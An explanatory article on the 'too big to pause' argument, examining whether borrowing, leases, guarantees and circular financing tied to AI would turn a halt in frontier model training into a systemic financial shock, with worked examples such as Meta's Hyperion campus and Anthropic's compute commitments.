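# The "too big to pause" argument: AI debt, financial stability and halting frontier development

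## What does the "too big to pause" argument say, and who makes it?

The "too big to pause" argument is a financial objection to halting the development of more capable artificial intelligence. It holds that so much borrowed and promised money now depends on continued AI progress that a deliberate stop would destabilize the whole financial system, and that nobody can therefore risk one. The phrase covers several related claims and has no founding text. The officials, investors and writers who come closest to making the argument usually state one part of it and imply the rest.

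The money passes along a chain of companies, starting with the frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others), which train the most capable models. They need huge numbers of specialised chips, both to train new models and for inference, which means running finished models for users. Labs rent much of this computing power from hyperscalers and neoclouds. The hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-center companies (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), while the neoclouds are younger companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent out the computing power. Both groups buy their chips above all from Nvidia. BofA Global Research expects the five hyperscalers to spend around $795 billion on capital projects in 2026 and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026), and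 much of that goes to chipmakers.

*No AI company is too big to fail*, by the Democratic US senator Adam Schiff (2026), describes how hyperscalers used to pay for data centers out of the profits of their older businesses and now borrow as well. Smaller infrastructure companies borrow against their chips, buildings and future rent. The money comes from banks, insurers, pension funds and private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and insurers make in place of banks or public bond markets. Many of the loans go through special-purpose vehicles, separate companies that each own a single project and borrow against it so that the debt stays off the sponsor's balance sheet.

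Two kinds of contract link the companies in the chain. A purchase commitment obliges a company to buy or rent computing capacity in future years, but it is not borrowed money. In circular financing, an AI company receives investment or credit from a supplier and promises to buy from that supplier. If the AI company then cuts its orders, the supplier loses sales and also loses on its investment.

A loss of this kind can be very large without being systemic. A systemic shock impairs the financial system's basic services, such as lending and payments, and so harms people who had no stake in AI. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group, has estimated the effect of a $10 trillion fall in the value of shares. Each dollar of lost stock wealth cuts consumer spending by about two cents, so households would spend about $200 billion less, or 0.65% of GDP. Bivens calls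 that a heavy drag, but probably too small to push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. The 2008 crisis did more damage per dollar lost, partly because half the lost wealth was in housing, where the effect on spending is two or three times as strong, and because the financing was so fragile.

Fragility here comes mostly from leverage, or borrowing, which magnifies the effect of losses on the borrower's own capital. A lender with $5 of its own capital behind every $100 of loans is insolvent once it loses more than 5% of what it lent. An investor who bought the same assets without borrowing would be about 5% poorer but still solvent.

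### Four kinds of pause

People use the word "pause" for at least four different acts, and each would leave a different bill.

The mildest kind of pause is a stop by one lab. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely (quoted in Eli Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If one lab stopped, rivals could take over its customers and perhaps its rented chips, so the damage would depend on how much the lab had promised, and to whom.

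From here on, "pause" on its own means a training pause, in which all frontier labs stop training more capable models but keep serving the ones they have. Income from subscriptions and other inference would continue, but demand for ever more computing power to train the next generation would shrink. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training during a conference panel in November 2026.

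A training cap limits the size of training runs and lets labs work freely below that limit. A cap set well above today's largest runs would have little effect for some time, while one set below them would come close to a training pause. Either a cap or a pause would probably be enforced through hardware. The campaign group PauseAI proposes tracking sales of AI chips, arguing that a large training site's power supply and custom buildings are hard to hide. It also sees the loss of any business incentive, which worries investors, as a benefit because fewer people would then try to build in secret.

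A ban on new data centers, by contrast, would let training continue, but only on existing machines. A photograph in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026) shows marchers in London who were protesting against the spread of data centers and wanted development paused until Parliament had legislated. A construction ban would hurt builders and chipmakers first. Owners of finished data centers might gain, since their capacity would become scarcer.

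None of these is the "pacing" that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed in September 2026. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Altman explicitly said pacing does not mean stopping. Progress would stay rapid, he said, but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". An argument against a full stop may have little force against pacing.

### The argument in steps

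Written out, the case against a pause looks like this:

1. **Exposure.** Companies and investors have borrowed, lent and promised very large sums for AI.
2. **Dependence.** Borrowers can repay, and keep their promises, only if frontier models go on improving.
3. **Spread.** If they cannot, the losses will travel beyond the AI industry to banks, insurers and other lenders.
4. **Inability to absorb.** Shareholders, reserves and bank capital are too thin to take those losses without defaults or a cut in lending.
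5. **Conclusion.** A pause would therefore cause a systemic shock, so there should be no pause.

Each premise can fail on its own, so later sections test them separately. Premise 2 is unusual because few creditors of heavily indebted industries need the product to keep getting better. A data center might repay its loans by serving existing models, with no further progress. In support of the premise, James Humphries of Mindset Wealth Management told Reuters that AI chip and infrastructure shares had "long priced in an uninterrupted capex [capital spending] boom". That is good evidence about share prices but weaker evidence about debt, because a company can keep paying its lenders even if its shares lose half their value.

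Finance professors disagree about premise 3, even about the direction of the effect. In an expert panel published in Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026), Darrell Duffie of Stanford said that the feedback between providers and users of funding makes the system more fragile. Jonathan Parker of MIT replied, in effect, that when chip suppliers lend to chip users, more of the risk stays inside the sector and out of banks and pension funds.

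The step from premise 4 to the conclusion also relies on an unstated comparison. The risk of a financial crisis is a reason against a pause, but its strength depends on what the pause is meant to prevent. Someone who thinks unchecked development could kill everyone would accept a repeat of the 2008 crisis to stop it. The first four premises also support other policies just as well. Open Markets Institute's *Brace for Impact*, written with Americans for Financial Reform, starts from similar vulnerabilities and urges policymakers to protect the public before a crash. If they succeeded, a pause would also do less financial damage.

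### Who makes it

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, has come closest to making the argument outright. In November 2025 he wrote that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession, according to Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* (2025), and added: "We can't afford to go backwards." His post cited a Wall Street Journal report on AI's contribution to the economy in the first half of that year. Asianet Newsable gives the figure as nearly half of GDP but must mean GDP growth, since a year later Schiff put the whole industry at 3.6% of the economy. Some readers took the post as a plea for a bailout, but Sacks replied the next day that he opposed bailouts and saw no need for one.

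Sacks made the stronger statement in May 2026, when he wrote, "At this point, stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U ..." According to Bove (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, the statement was based on a claim that AI had supplied 75% of US growth in the first quarter.

Both statements are about growth, and neither mentions lenders, defaults or banks, so Sacks reaches something like the conclusion without using premises 3 and 4. The May post also shifts from a claim about spending to one about progress. The growth figures count what companies spend on computers, software and research, so an improvement in a model's capabilities does not in itself add to them. Stopping progress would halt growth only if it also halted the spending, and whether it would is close to the question that premise 2 raises.

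By September 2026 Sacks sounded rather different. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that after Amodei and Altman asked for help in slowing the frontier, Sacks told their companies to go ahead and slow down. He objected to their also wanting a waiver from antitrust law, "so you can form a cartel", and an official approval process that would override product liability. He may have meant this more as a dare than an invitation. Even so, his response fits poorly with the view that stopping AI means stopping the economy, and it suggests that he minds a halt much less when the state has no part in it.

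Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has described the same dependence, though he was worried about an unintended technical stall rather than a pause. He told The Guardian, in remarks reproduced in Futurism's *Racing to a Red Light*, that there is "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", and that this could cause a real financial crash because many of the people putting trillions into AI expect advances to continue at the current pace. His warning counts against a pause only if investors would react to both in the same way, and they might not. A stall would suggest that the technology had less potential than they had paid for, while a pause on safety grounds would suggest nearly the reverse. The designers of a pause could also announce it in advance, phase it in and say what would end it. But investors could find a pause harder to wait out than a stall if they saw no date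 at which training would resume.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), applies the reasoning to a deliberate halt. Wolajacy argues that markets panic easily and investment momentum is hard to restart, so "a pause probably equals an AI winter", a long stretch in which funding dries up. However, wolajacy is concerned that superintelligence might never arrive, and hardly considers damage to lenders.

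Anton Leicht's essay on OpenAI's political position, *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, gives the fullest account of why anyone would want to make such an argument. Leicht doubts that the company's main aim is a bailout. A reputation for being indispensable is useful well before a bailout, because it reassures investors and makes it politically harder to withdraw government support for AI. Leicht imagines the pitch to a president as "Do you really want to preside over a huge stock market crash". The reputation rests on the link between AI and a rising stock market, on OpenAI's deals with powerful companies and governments, and on AI's value as an economic and strategic resource. Leicht is writing about bailouts, but all of these would work equally well as arguments against a pause.

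Financial officials have stated premises of the argument without concluding that AI is too big to pause. *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, said in November 2026 that the world economy was standing on one leg, "the AI leg", and that a wobble could threaten financial stability. Her warning is about concentration and would apply whether the wobble came from a pause, a stall or disappointment with profits.

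### "Too big to fail" and the race with China

The phrase "too big to pause" adapts "too big to fail", which was used in 2008 to describe banks so central that governments felt forced to rescue them. *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, raised that question in August 2026. *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) suggests that the industry may go through a crisis on its way to prosperity.

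"Too big to pause" differs from "too big to fail", which is about whether the state should spend public money to save a firm that has failed or is about to. "Too big to pause" is about whether a government or a lab may choose to stop frontier training when nothing has failed yet. It is an argument for protecting that activity, and it doesn't require any single firm to matter. Leicht notes that it is hard in practice to separate needing AI from needing OpenAI, but the two differ when a single lab pauses, because the rest of the industry carries on.

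The two claims can also conflict. If the state would rescue the lenders, the economy could survive a pause at public expense, and premise 4 is much weaker. Expecting a rescue may also encourage more borrowing, which economists call moral hazard. Leicht expects no rescue for OpenAI, partly because past ones went to firms with many workers in important states, such as the carmakers in 2008–09, or with military value, such as Lockheed in 1971. Sacks rejects bailouts and has also warned against stopping. Those positions are consistent, but they leave few options if Bengio's wall appears.

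Most prominent opponents of a pause argue on grounds other than debt. On the panel with Hendrycks, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin reports. President Trump objects that a slowdown would endanger America's lead over China, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and Lifland quotes him citing the danger of authoritarian states building AI first, the benefits of the technology and a belief that it can be made safely.

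The China argument is separate from the financial one, although both conclude that AI development should continue and Sacks has used both. At Davos in January 2026, he warned that pessimism could cause America to lose the AI race, as Fortune (2026) reported. A verified agreement under which China also stopped would address most of the worry about the race, but the American loans would remain outstanding, and paying them down would not slow Chinese labs.

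## How much has been borrowed and promised for AI, and who would be owed it?

In November 2026, two central banks published totals of what the biggest companies in AI have borrowed and promised. Each total is about $4 trillion, though the two cover different lists of companies. Only about a fifth of the American total has already been lent. Most of the rest is promises to pay rent, buy computing power or cover other companies' shortfalls, and some of those payments may never fall due. A pause would affect each kind of obligation differently, so the makeup of the total matters at least as much as its size.

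### Debt, leases, contracts, guarantees and plans

A company that has issued debt already has the money and must repay it on fixed dates, whatever happens to AI. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, tracks seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom. Together they owed more than $800 billion by the middle of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Michael Barr, a Fed governor, seems to have been more cautious. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as expecting the companies to pass that mark by the end of the year. The figure covers all their debt, including borrowing unrelated to AI. The Fed has also sorted debt by purpose, and estimates that borrowers of all kinds owe more than $1.1 trillion in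 publicly issued debt tied to advanced computing.

A data center lease commits a company to years of rent, often on a building that the developer has not finished. American accounting rules put a lease on the tenant's balance sheet only once it begins, so a company's reported debt can leave out a great deal of future rent that it owes. The rating agency Moody's found that the five hyperscalers had $969 billion of lease commitments at the end of 2025, including $662 billion for leases that had not begun, according to Fortune's *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data-center buildout*. David Gonzales of Moody's described the $662 billion as "yet to be on the balance sheet" rather than missing. That amount equaled 113% of the five companies' adjusted debt, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026).

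Six months later, the seven companies in the Fed's figures had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started. Some of that increase may come from counting more companies. But EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports Barr as saying that obligations outside the balance sheet are growing faster than recorded debt, so most of the increase is probably real.

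Many contracts to buy chips, electricity or computing capacity are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays an agreed minimum even if it no longer wants the goods. A company that stopped training larger models would still owe that minimum, though it might persuade the supplier to wait or might find somebody else to use the capacity.

Under a guarantee, by contrast, a company pays only if something goes wrong. The most important kind here is the residual-value guarantee, a promise about what an asset will be worth when a lease or loan ends. Suppose a tenant guarantees that a building will be worth $10 billion when it leaves. If the building is then worth $7 billion, the tenant pays the owner $3 billion, and if it is worth $11 billion, the tenant pays nothing. Shaping Tomorrow explains that companies prefer short leases because AI hardware is useful for only four to six years, and that they can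 use a guarantee to back a short lease without recording a liability. Similarly, chip designers can help weaker customers borrow by guaranteeing the value of the chips that a lab or neocloud offers as collateral.

The Fed estimates that its seven companies have more than $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts and residual-value guarantees combined. This total hides a large difference between the two, because the buyer must pay under a take-or-pay contract in good times and bad, while a guarantee may never require any payment.

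The spending plans a company announces to investors don't bind it until it signs contracts. S&P Global, another rating agency, predicted that the five hyperscalers would spend about $750 billion on capital projects in 2026, or 38% of their revenue, and $1 trillion a year by 2029, according to fi-desk's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026). BofA's forecast is much steeper, with spending passing $1 trillion in 2027. The companies will pay for a good part of this out of income, and they could cancel anything they have not yet contracted for. Adding planned spending to the other layers would also count some purchases twice, since a chip order signed this year is part of next year's capital spending.

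### The Bank of England's $4 trillion

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which is a good reason to look beyond reported debt. The Bank estimates the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), this combines the debt they have already issued with their leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, which are promises to provide money if another company's funding falls through. The list does not include spending plans that are not yet under contract.

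Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, names the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. SpaceX, a rocket company, is new to such lists, but in November 2026 it arranged $32 billion of debt to pay for access to chips.

The Fed's figures for debt, unstarted leases, and contracts and guarantees add up to more than $3.8 trillion, which is close to the Bank's total. This agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it isn't really independent evidence, because five companies appear on both lists and both central banks presumably started from the same published accounts. The only difference between the lists is that the Fed includes Nvidia and Broadcom, while the Bank includes SpaceX. Adding the two totals to get $8 trillion would therefore count most of the same obligations twice.

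Both central banks were counting what companies might have to pay, not estimating losses. A company that pays rent gets a data center in return, which it can use or rent out at a profit. A lender loses money only if the borrower stops paying and the collateral doesn't cover the debt. Guarantees inflate the count further. Barr described the Fed's off-balance-sheet figure as a "potential maximum nominal value", which means it includes guarantees at the most they could ever cost.

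The Fed's off-balance-sheet figures are also nominal, which means they do not discount payments due far in the future. At 5% interest, a company could meet a $100 bill due in ten years by setting aside about $61 today. A trillion dollars of rent spread evenly over 15 years comes to about $67 billion a year. The Fed cautions that its off-balance-sheet figures are "not directly comparable" with debt.

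But losses could also exceed $4 trillion. The Bank's total leaves out the neoclouds and data-center developers, which have large debts of their own and weaker credit than Microsoft or Alphabet. It also leaves out any fall in share prices, and whatever the labs have promised without a hyperscaler's guarantee.

### New bonds in 2026

Bonds are the most visible part of this debt because companies sell most of them publicly. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies, the ones that rating agencies consider unlikely to default, which implies total issuance of about $3.8 trillion a year. With chipmakers and data-center operators included, the industry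 will borrow more in 2026 than the governments of some large rich countries, including the United Kingdom. The forecast looks safe because hyperscalers had already raised more than $300 billion, in nine currencies, by late November, according to Bloomberg data cited by Faisal.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts the hyperscalers at about 10% of global investment-grade issuance in 2026, up from under 1% in 2024, according to The Culled Criterion's *IMF Maps Circular AI Financing Into the Investment-Grade Bond Market* (2026). The difference from the Bank's 8% is small and could come from counting different companies or months.

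The Fed puts the share at about 31%, up from less than 6% in 2023. Its figure is so much higher because it counts every borrower in advanced computing and compares them only with other nonfinancial companies, which leaves out the very large volume of bonds that banks issue. The Fed found that debt issuance tied to advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, about five times the total for all of 2023.

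Estimates for 2025 vary almost as much. Fi-desk puts American hyperscalers' direct borrowing that year at $70 billion, and reports that they raised $115 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Yuri Seliger, an analyst at Bank of America, had counted $121 billion by mid-November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). His total includes $27 billion for a Meta data center in Louisiana, which Meta did not borrow itself. Without that money, the total is $94 billion. The estimates differ partly over whether a debt belongs to the company that signed for it or the company whose payments will service it.

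These figures all measure new borrowing within a period. They don't subtract bonds the companies repaid, so adding up several years of them doesn't show how much the companies owe.

### How one dollar becomes several

*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarizes the IMF's review of 14 circular financing deals since 2023. In these deals AI companies received about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments, or on average about $1.47 of promised purchases per dollar of financing.

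Adding the three numbers to get $2.35 trillion of exposure would count some of the money twice, because the equity and debt will pay for many of the purchases that make up the $1.4 trillion.

A small example shows how far this can go. A chipmaker invests $1 in a lab. The lab signs a contract to rent $1 of computing power from a neocloud. The neocloud shows that contract to a private credit fund, borrows $1 against it and orders $1 of chips from the same chipmaker. The fund had borrowed half of its dollar from a bank. Someone who went through the accounts of all five would find these entries:

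| Entry | Kind of exposure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's stake in the lab | Equity | $1.00 |
| Lab's contract with the neocloud | Purchase commitment | $1.00 |
| Neocloud's loan from the fund | Debt | $1.00 |
| Neocloud's chip order | Purchase commitment | $1.00 |
| Fund's loan from the bank | Debt | $0.50 |
| **Total** | | **$4.50** |

The entries add up to $4.50, although the whole chain has produced only $1 of chips. If things go well, the lab spends the chipmaker's dollar on rent, the neocloud uses the rent to repay the fund, and the fund repays the bank. If the lab instead spends the dollar on salaries and then fails, the chipmaker loses its $1 stake and the fund loses up to $1, depending on what the chips sell for second-hand. The bank's 50 cents is part of the fund's dollar, so any loss to the bank is already counted in the fund's loss. Leaving interest aside, together they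 can lose at most $2, less than half of the recorded exposure.

Adding the central banks' totals to the IMF's could also count some commitments twice, because hyperscalers and Nvidia are parties to many circular deals. Although double counting exaggerates the possible losses, the chain is no safer, since in the example a single failure reaches the chipmaker, the neocloud, the fund and perhaps the bank.

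### Hyperion, from sponsor to final investor

Meta's financing of Hyperion, its data center campus in Louisiana, has become the best-known example of off-balance-sheet borrowing for AI. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a March 2026 note from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes the general method. Sponsors set up a special-purpose vehicle to build or buy a data center and put in some equity. The vehicle borrows the rest by selling debt privately to selected investors. The hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake, signs a long lease or a contract for the capacity, and may add guarantees. The vehicle uses the hyperscaler's rent to service the debt.

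Hyperion follows this pattern closely. Meta announced in October 2025 that it had formed a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm with a large private credit business. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The project's cost of about $27 billion covers the buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment.

Most of the money came from bond investors. A vehicle on Blue Owl's side of the venture issued the debt, and the asset manager PIMCO was the lead buyer. PIMCO invests on behalf of clients such as pension funds, insurers and owners of its bond funds, so those clients are the ultimate lenders. Meta's rent, which passes through the joint venture, will repay them.

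Meta will rent the whole campus, but its initial lease lasts only four years, with options to extend. Few investors would lend for decades against four years of rent, so Meta also gave a residual-value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves during that time and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta must make up the difference. Shaping Tomorrow puts the guarantee at $28 billion, slightly more than the cost of the project.

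The BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because the obligations are close to debt in economic terms but stay largely off the company's balance sheet. Meta pays rent for years instead of a large construction bill, and someone else owes most of the debt. Unlike an ordinary borrower, Meta can end the lease after four years, but the guarantee makes that expensive if data centers have lost value by then.

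If a pause left Hyperion half empty, Meta would bear most of the losses during the years the guarantee covers. The bondholders would depend mainly on Meta's ability to pay, and Meta earns most of its money from advertising. Lenders to a similar campus with a neocloud tenant and no guarantee would be far more exposed, even if the amount borrowed were the same.

Hyperion is also easy to count more than once. A tally that included both the $27 billion of debt and the $28 billion guarantee would come to $55 billion, about twice what the campus cost, even without Meta's rent.

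### Who holds the exposure

Much of the $4 trillion is owed directly to landlords, as rent, and to chipmakers, power companies and other suppliers, under purchase commitments, rather than to financial institutions. But some of these creditors have borrowed against the contracts, as the Hyperion venture did against Meta's lease, so lenders often depend indirectly on the same payments.

The Fed found that the largest American bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies that take part in financing AI. Lichtenberg and EconoTimes both say this includes large technology companies, data-center developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and utilities. The amount that actually depends on AI must be smaller, because some of these companies also do business unrelated to AI. A power company may borrow to build lines to a data center, but it also serves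 homes and factories, and a private credit fund may lend to dentists as well as to neoclouds.

Some of the exposure reaches banks through credit lines to investment funds. A fund can borrow up to the line's limit whenever it chooses, so the bank has committed the full amount even if the fund has drawn only part of it. In May 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, put banks' drawn and undrawn credit lines to private credit at about $220 billion. Shaping Tomorrow, which reports this figure, says it understates the connection and that commercial estimates run from $270 billion to $500 billion. These lines support private credit in every industry, so only part of them finances AI. The BIS found that banks also provide funding lines to the vehicles that own data centers, so a bank can lend to a project through a fund or through the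 vehicle without making an ordinary loan to anyone who uses AI.

Banks are trying to pass some of this risk on. Faisal writes that Citi and JPMorgan have reportedly been marketing portfolios of AI-related loans to other investors, and that the Spanish bank BBVA is considering a deal to shift the risk on about €500 million of data-centre loans. In such a deal, the loans can stay on the bank's books while outside investors bear part of any loss. The bank's reported lending then overstates what it could lose. But if the outside investors are funds that borrow from banks, some of the risk returns to banks through that borrowing.

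The BIS names private credit funds among the main holders of debt issued by data-center vehicles. According to the FSB, private credit worldwide totaled between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion at the end of 2024, with a concentration in technology. That estimate covers loans to all industries and predates the largest year and a half of AI borrowing, so it doesn't measure how much private credit has gone into AI since. Faisal reports that some funds have recently become choosier about data-center deals because they doubt the credit quality.

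A data-center project's debt is often divided into slices. Investors in the safest slice are repaid first and accept a lower interest rate, while investors in the riskiest slice earn more but take the first losses. The Fed found that business development companies, life insurers, high-yield bond funds and other private-debt vehicles hold the riskier slices. Business development companies are American investment funds that lend mainly to small and medium-sized companies, and many sell shares to the public. If the Fed is right, most of the first losses would fall on investors other than banks, although banks lend to some of the funds involved.

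Insurers and pension funds collect money now and pay it out decades later, so long-term debt with steady interest suits them. They can buy a hyperscaler's bonds, take part in a private sale like Hyperion's, or invest in a private credit fund that does the lending. Adding insurers' holdings to private credit funds' holdings would double-count the money insurers put into those funds.

Vamvakidis and Wu report that pension funds and insurers have moved more of their money into assets that are hard to sell quickly and increasingly rely on the same asset managers. Some of them hold private credit. Their exposure to AI is therefore probably growing, but the IMF's observation is about their portfolios in general, and neither the IMF nor the Fed gives a dollar figure for their AI holdings.

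**Bond funds** that buy investment-grade debt hold the hyperscalers' own bonds, which are the safest and most widely held part of AI borrowing. Many of these funds follow an index that weights each company by its outstanding debt. When hyperscalers borrow more, their weight rises and the funds buy more of their bonds, so ordinary savers lend more to AI without having chosen to. High-yield bond funds lend to companies with weaker ratings, which in AI tend to be developers and neoclouds.

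### Where the data are missing

Officials started looking closely at this borrowing only recently. The Fed's November 2026 report was the first to include a section on debt in the data-center buildout, and Lichtenberg found no such section in the previous five editions. Three months earlier, Gomes (2026) had warned in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* that complexity and financial innovation were now the Fed's challenge. The new section partly addresses that complaint by naming the kinds of institution that hold the riskier debt, but there are no published amounts for each kind.

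Private deals are the largest gap in the data on AI debt because borrowers and lenders can keep the terms to themselves. The Fed says this makes the total hard to measure. Estimates of banks' credit lines to private credit range from $220 billion to $500 billion, even though banks report these lines to their supervisors. International Banker's *Financing the AI Boom* (2026) reports that even creditors are asking who else has lent what. Barr thinks the uncertainty could make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

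The Fed's figure of nearly $1 trillion also covers only the largest American banking groups. BBVA's loans and the hyperscalers' bonds in nine currencies show that lenders outside the United States are involved too, but nobody has published a comparable total for European or Asian banks.

None of these totals separates debt that depends on training better models from debt that companies could repay by running the models they already have. This is the most serious omission for the argument against a pause. The central banks classify obligations by borrower and type of contract, and the same data center can often be used for both training and running models. Repayment of a loan on a building with a 15-year lease to Microsoft may not depend on which use the building is put to, but repayment of a loan to a neocloud may if its one large customer is renting chips for its next training run.

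## How would a halt in frontier training turn into losses for lenders?

If frontier training halted, a lab would need less computing power, or would find it harder to raise money, and would try to renegotiate its data center contracts or stop paying. The data center's owner would earn less and might break the terms of its loan. The lenders could seize the site and sell it, perhaps for less than the debt. After a few sales like that, other lenders might refuse to refinance older projects or fund new ones.

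Any of three protections can keep a halt in frontier training from causing losses for lenders. Labs owe much of their rent for chips whether or not they use them, richer companies have guaranteed some of the loans, and chips that were training models can serve customers instead. The number of protections varies by loan, from none to all three.

### Training, research and inference

The size of the initial shock depends on how labs divide their computing power between inference, which earns money now, and research and development (R&D), which includes training. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic leaned further toward R&D in 2025, spending $4.1 billion on computing for R&D and $2.7 billion on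 computing for inference, or about 60:40.

Anthropic's R&D share may have grown since then, though the published figures conflict. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, cites two figures from the company's prospectus for the first half of 2026: $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for R&D computing and infrastructure. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, puts the company's whole bill for compute and infrastructure at 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue, or about $9 billion, so the $9.7 billion must include something besides computing. Subtracting the $2.4 billion for serving customers from the $9 billion total leaves $6.6 billion, so R&D probably took up to three-quarters of the total.

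OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and synthetic data, which is training material that models generate. If those proportions still hold, a rule against final runs alone would idle about 5% of OpenAI's computing power, while a rule against all work on more capable models could idle half. The scope of a pause would therefore also determine the size of the financial shock, which the people drafting it may not realize.

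Even a broad rule would leave most of the world's AI chips in use. Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs, including those inside Google and Meta, used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they devote half to three-quarters of it to R&D, stopping all of that R&D would free at most a quarter to just over a third of the world's total.

Lenders are more exposed than current use suggests, however, because they are financing growth. Anthropic's spending on computing has been rising about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Lenders to a site that opens in 2028 are counting on demand for much more computing power than labs use today. A pause could prevent that growth in demand even if every existing chip stayed busy.

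### What a lab would still have to pay

A lab that stopped training would still have to pay for the computing capacity it had committed to buy. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The contracts run into the 2030s, and Zinner reports that Anthropic can end them only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. However, Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver capacity, so they still have to build the data centers first.

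Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, is much looser. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion there, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered everything. But after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can leave on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in the investment newsletter *Anthropic, Amended*, thinks Anthropic would drop this contract first. SpaceX earned 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from one customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. In a pause, SpaceX could lose much of its revenue within months, while Google and Amazon would still be owed years of minimum payments.

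A fixed payment protects the supplier only while the lab has the money to make it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand at Anthropic, and Cape Fear Advisors reports that the company expects to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the year to September 2027. At that rate, the $131 billion alone would cover nearly two years of payments, leaving aside salaries and other costs.

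After that, Anthropic would need revenue, and its customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. Kahn reports that contracts for future sales came to about $10.8 billion in June 2026, and that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that to meet its commitments it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". That statement is some of the best direct evidence for the claim that repayment depends on progress, although revenue could also grow because more people start using the existing models.

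A pause might also reduce Anthropic's new funding. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion portions that depend on Anthropic reaching milestones for computing capacity. Google has offered up to $20 billion and can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. A pause that delayed new capacity could therefore leave Anthropic with less money from Amazon while its minimum payments continued.

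### Guarantees and other uses for the chips

If a lab stops paying, the loss may fall on a guarantor instead of the lender. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion loan for chips that Anthropic is leasing for five years. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It must then cover any shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee, and the investors who hold it are repaid last. They charge 8.5% interest, against 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion, so the lenders have priced in the risk that Anthropic cannot pay.

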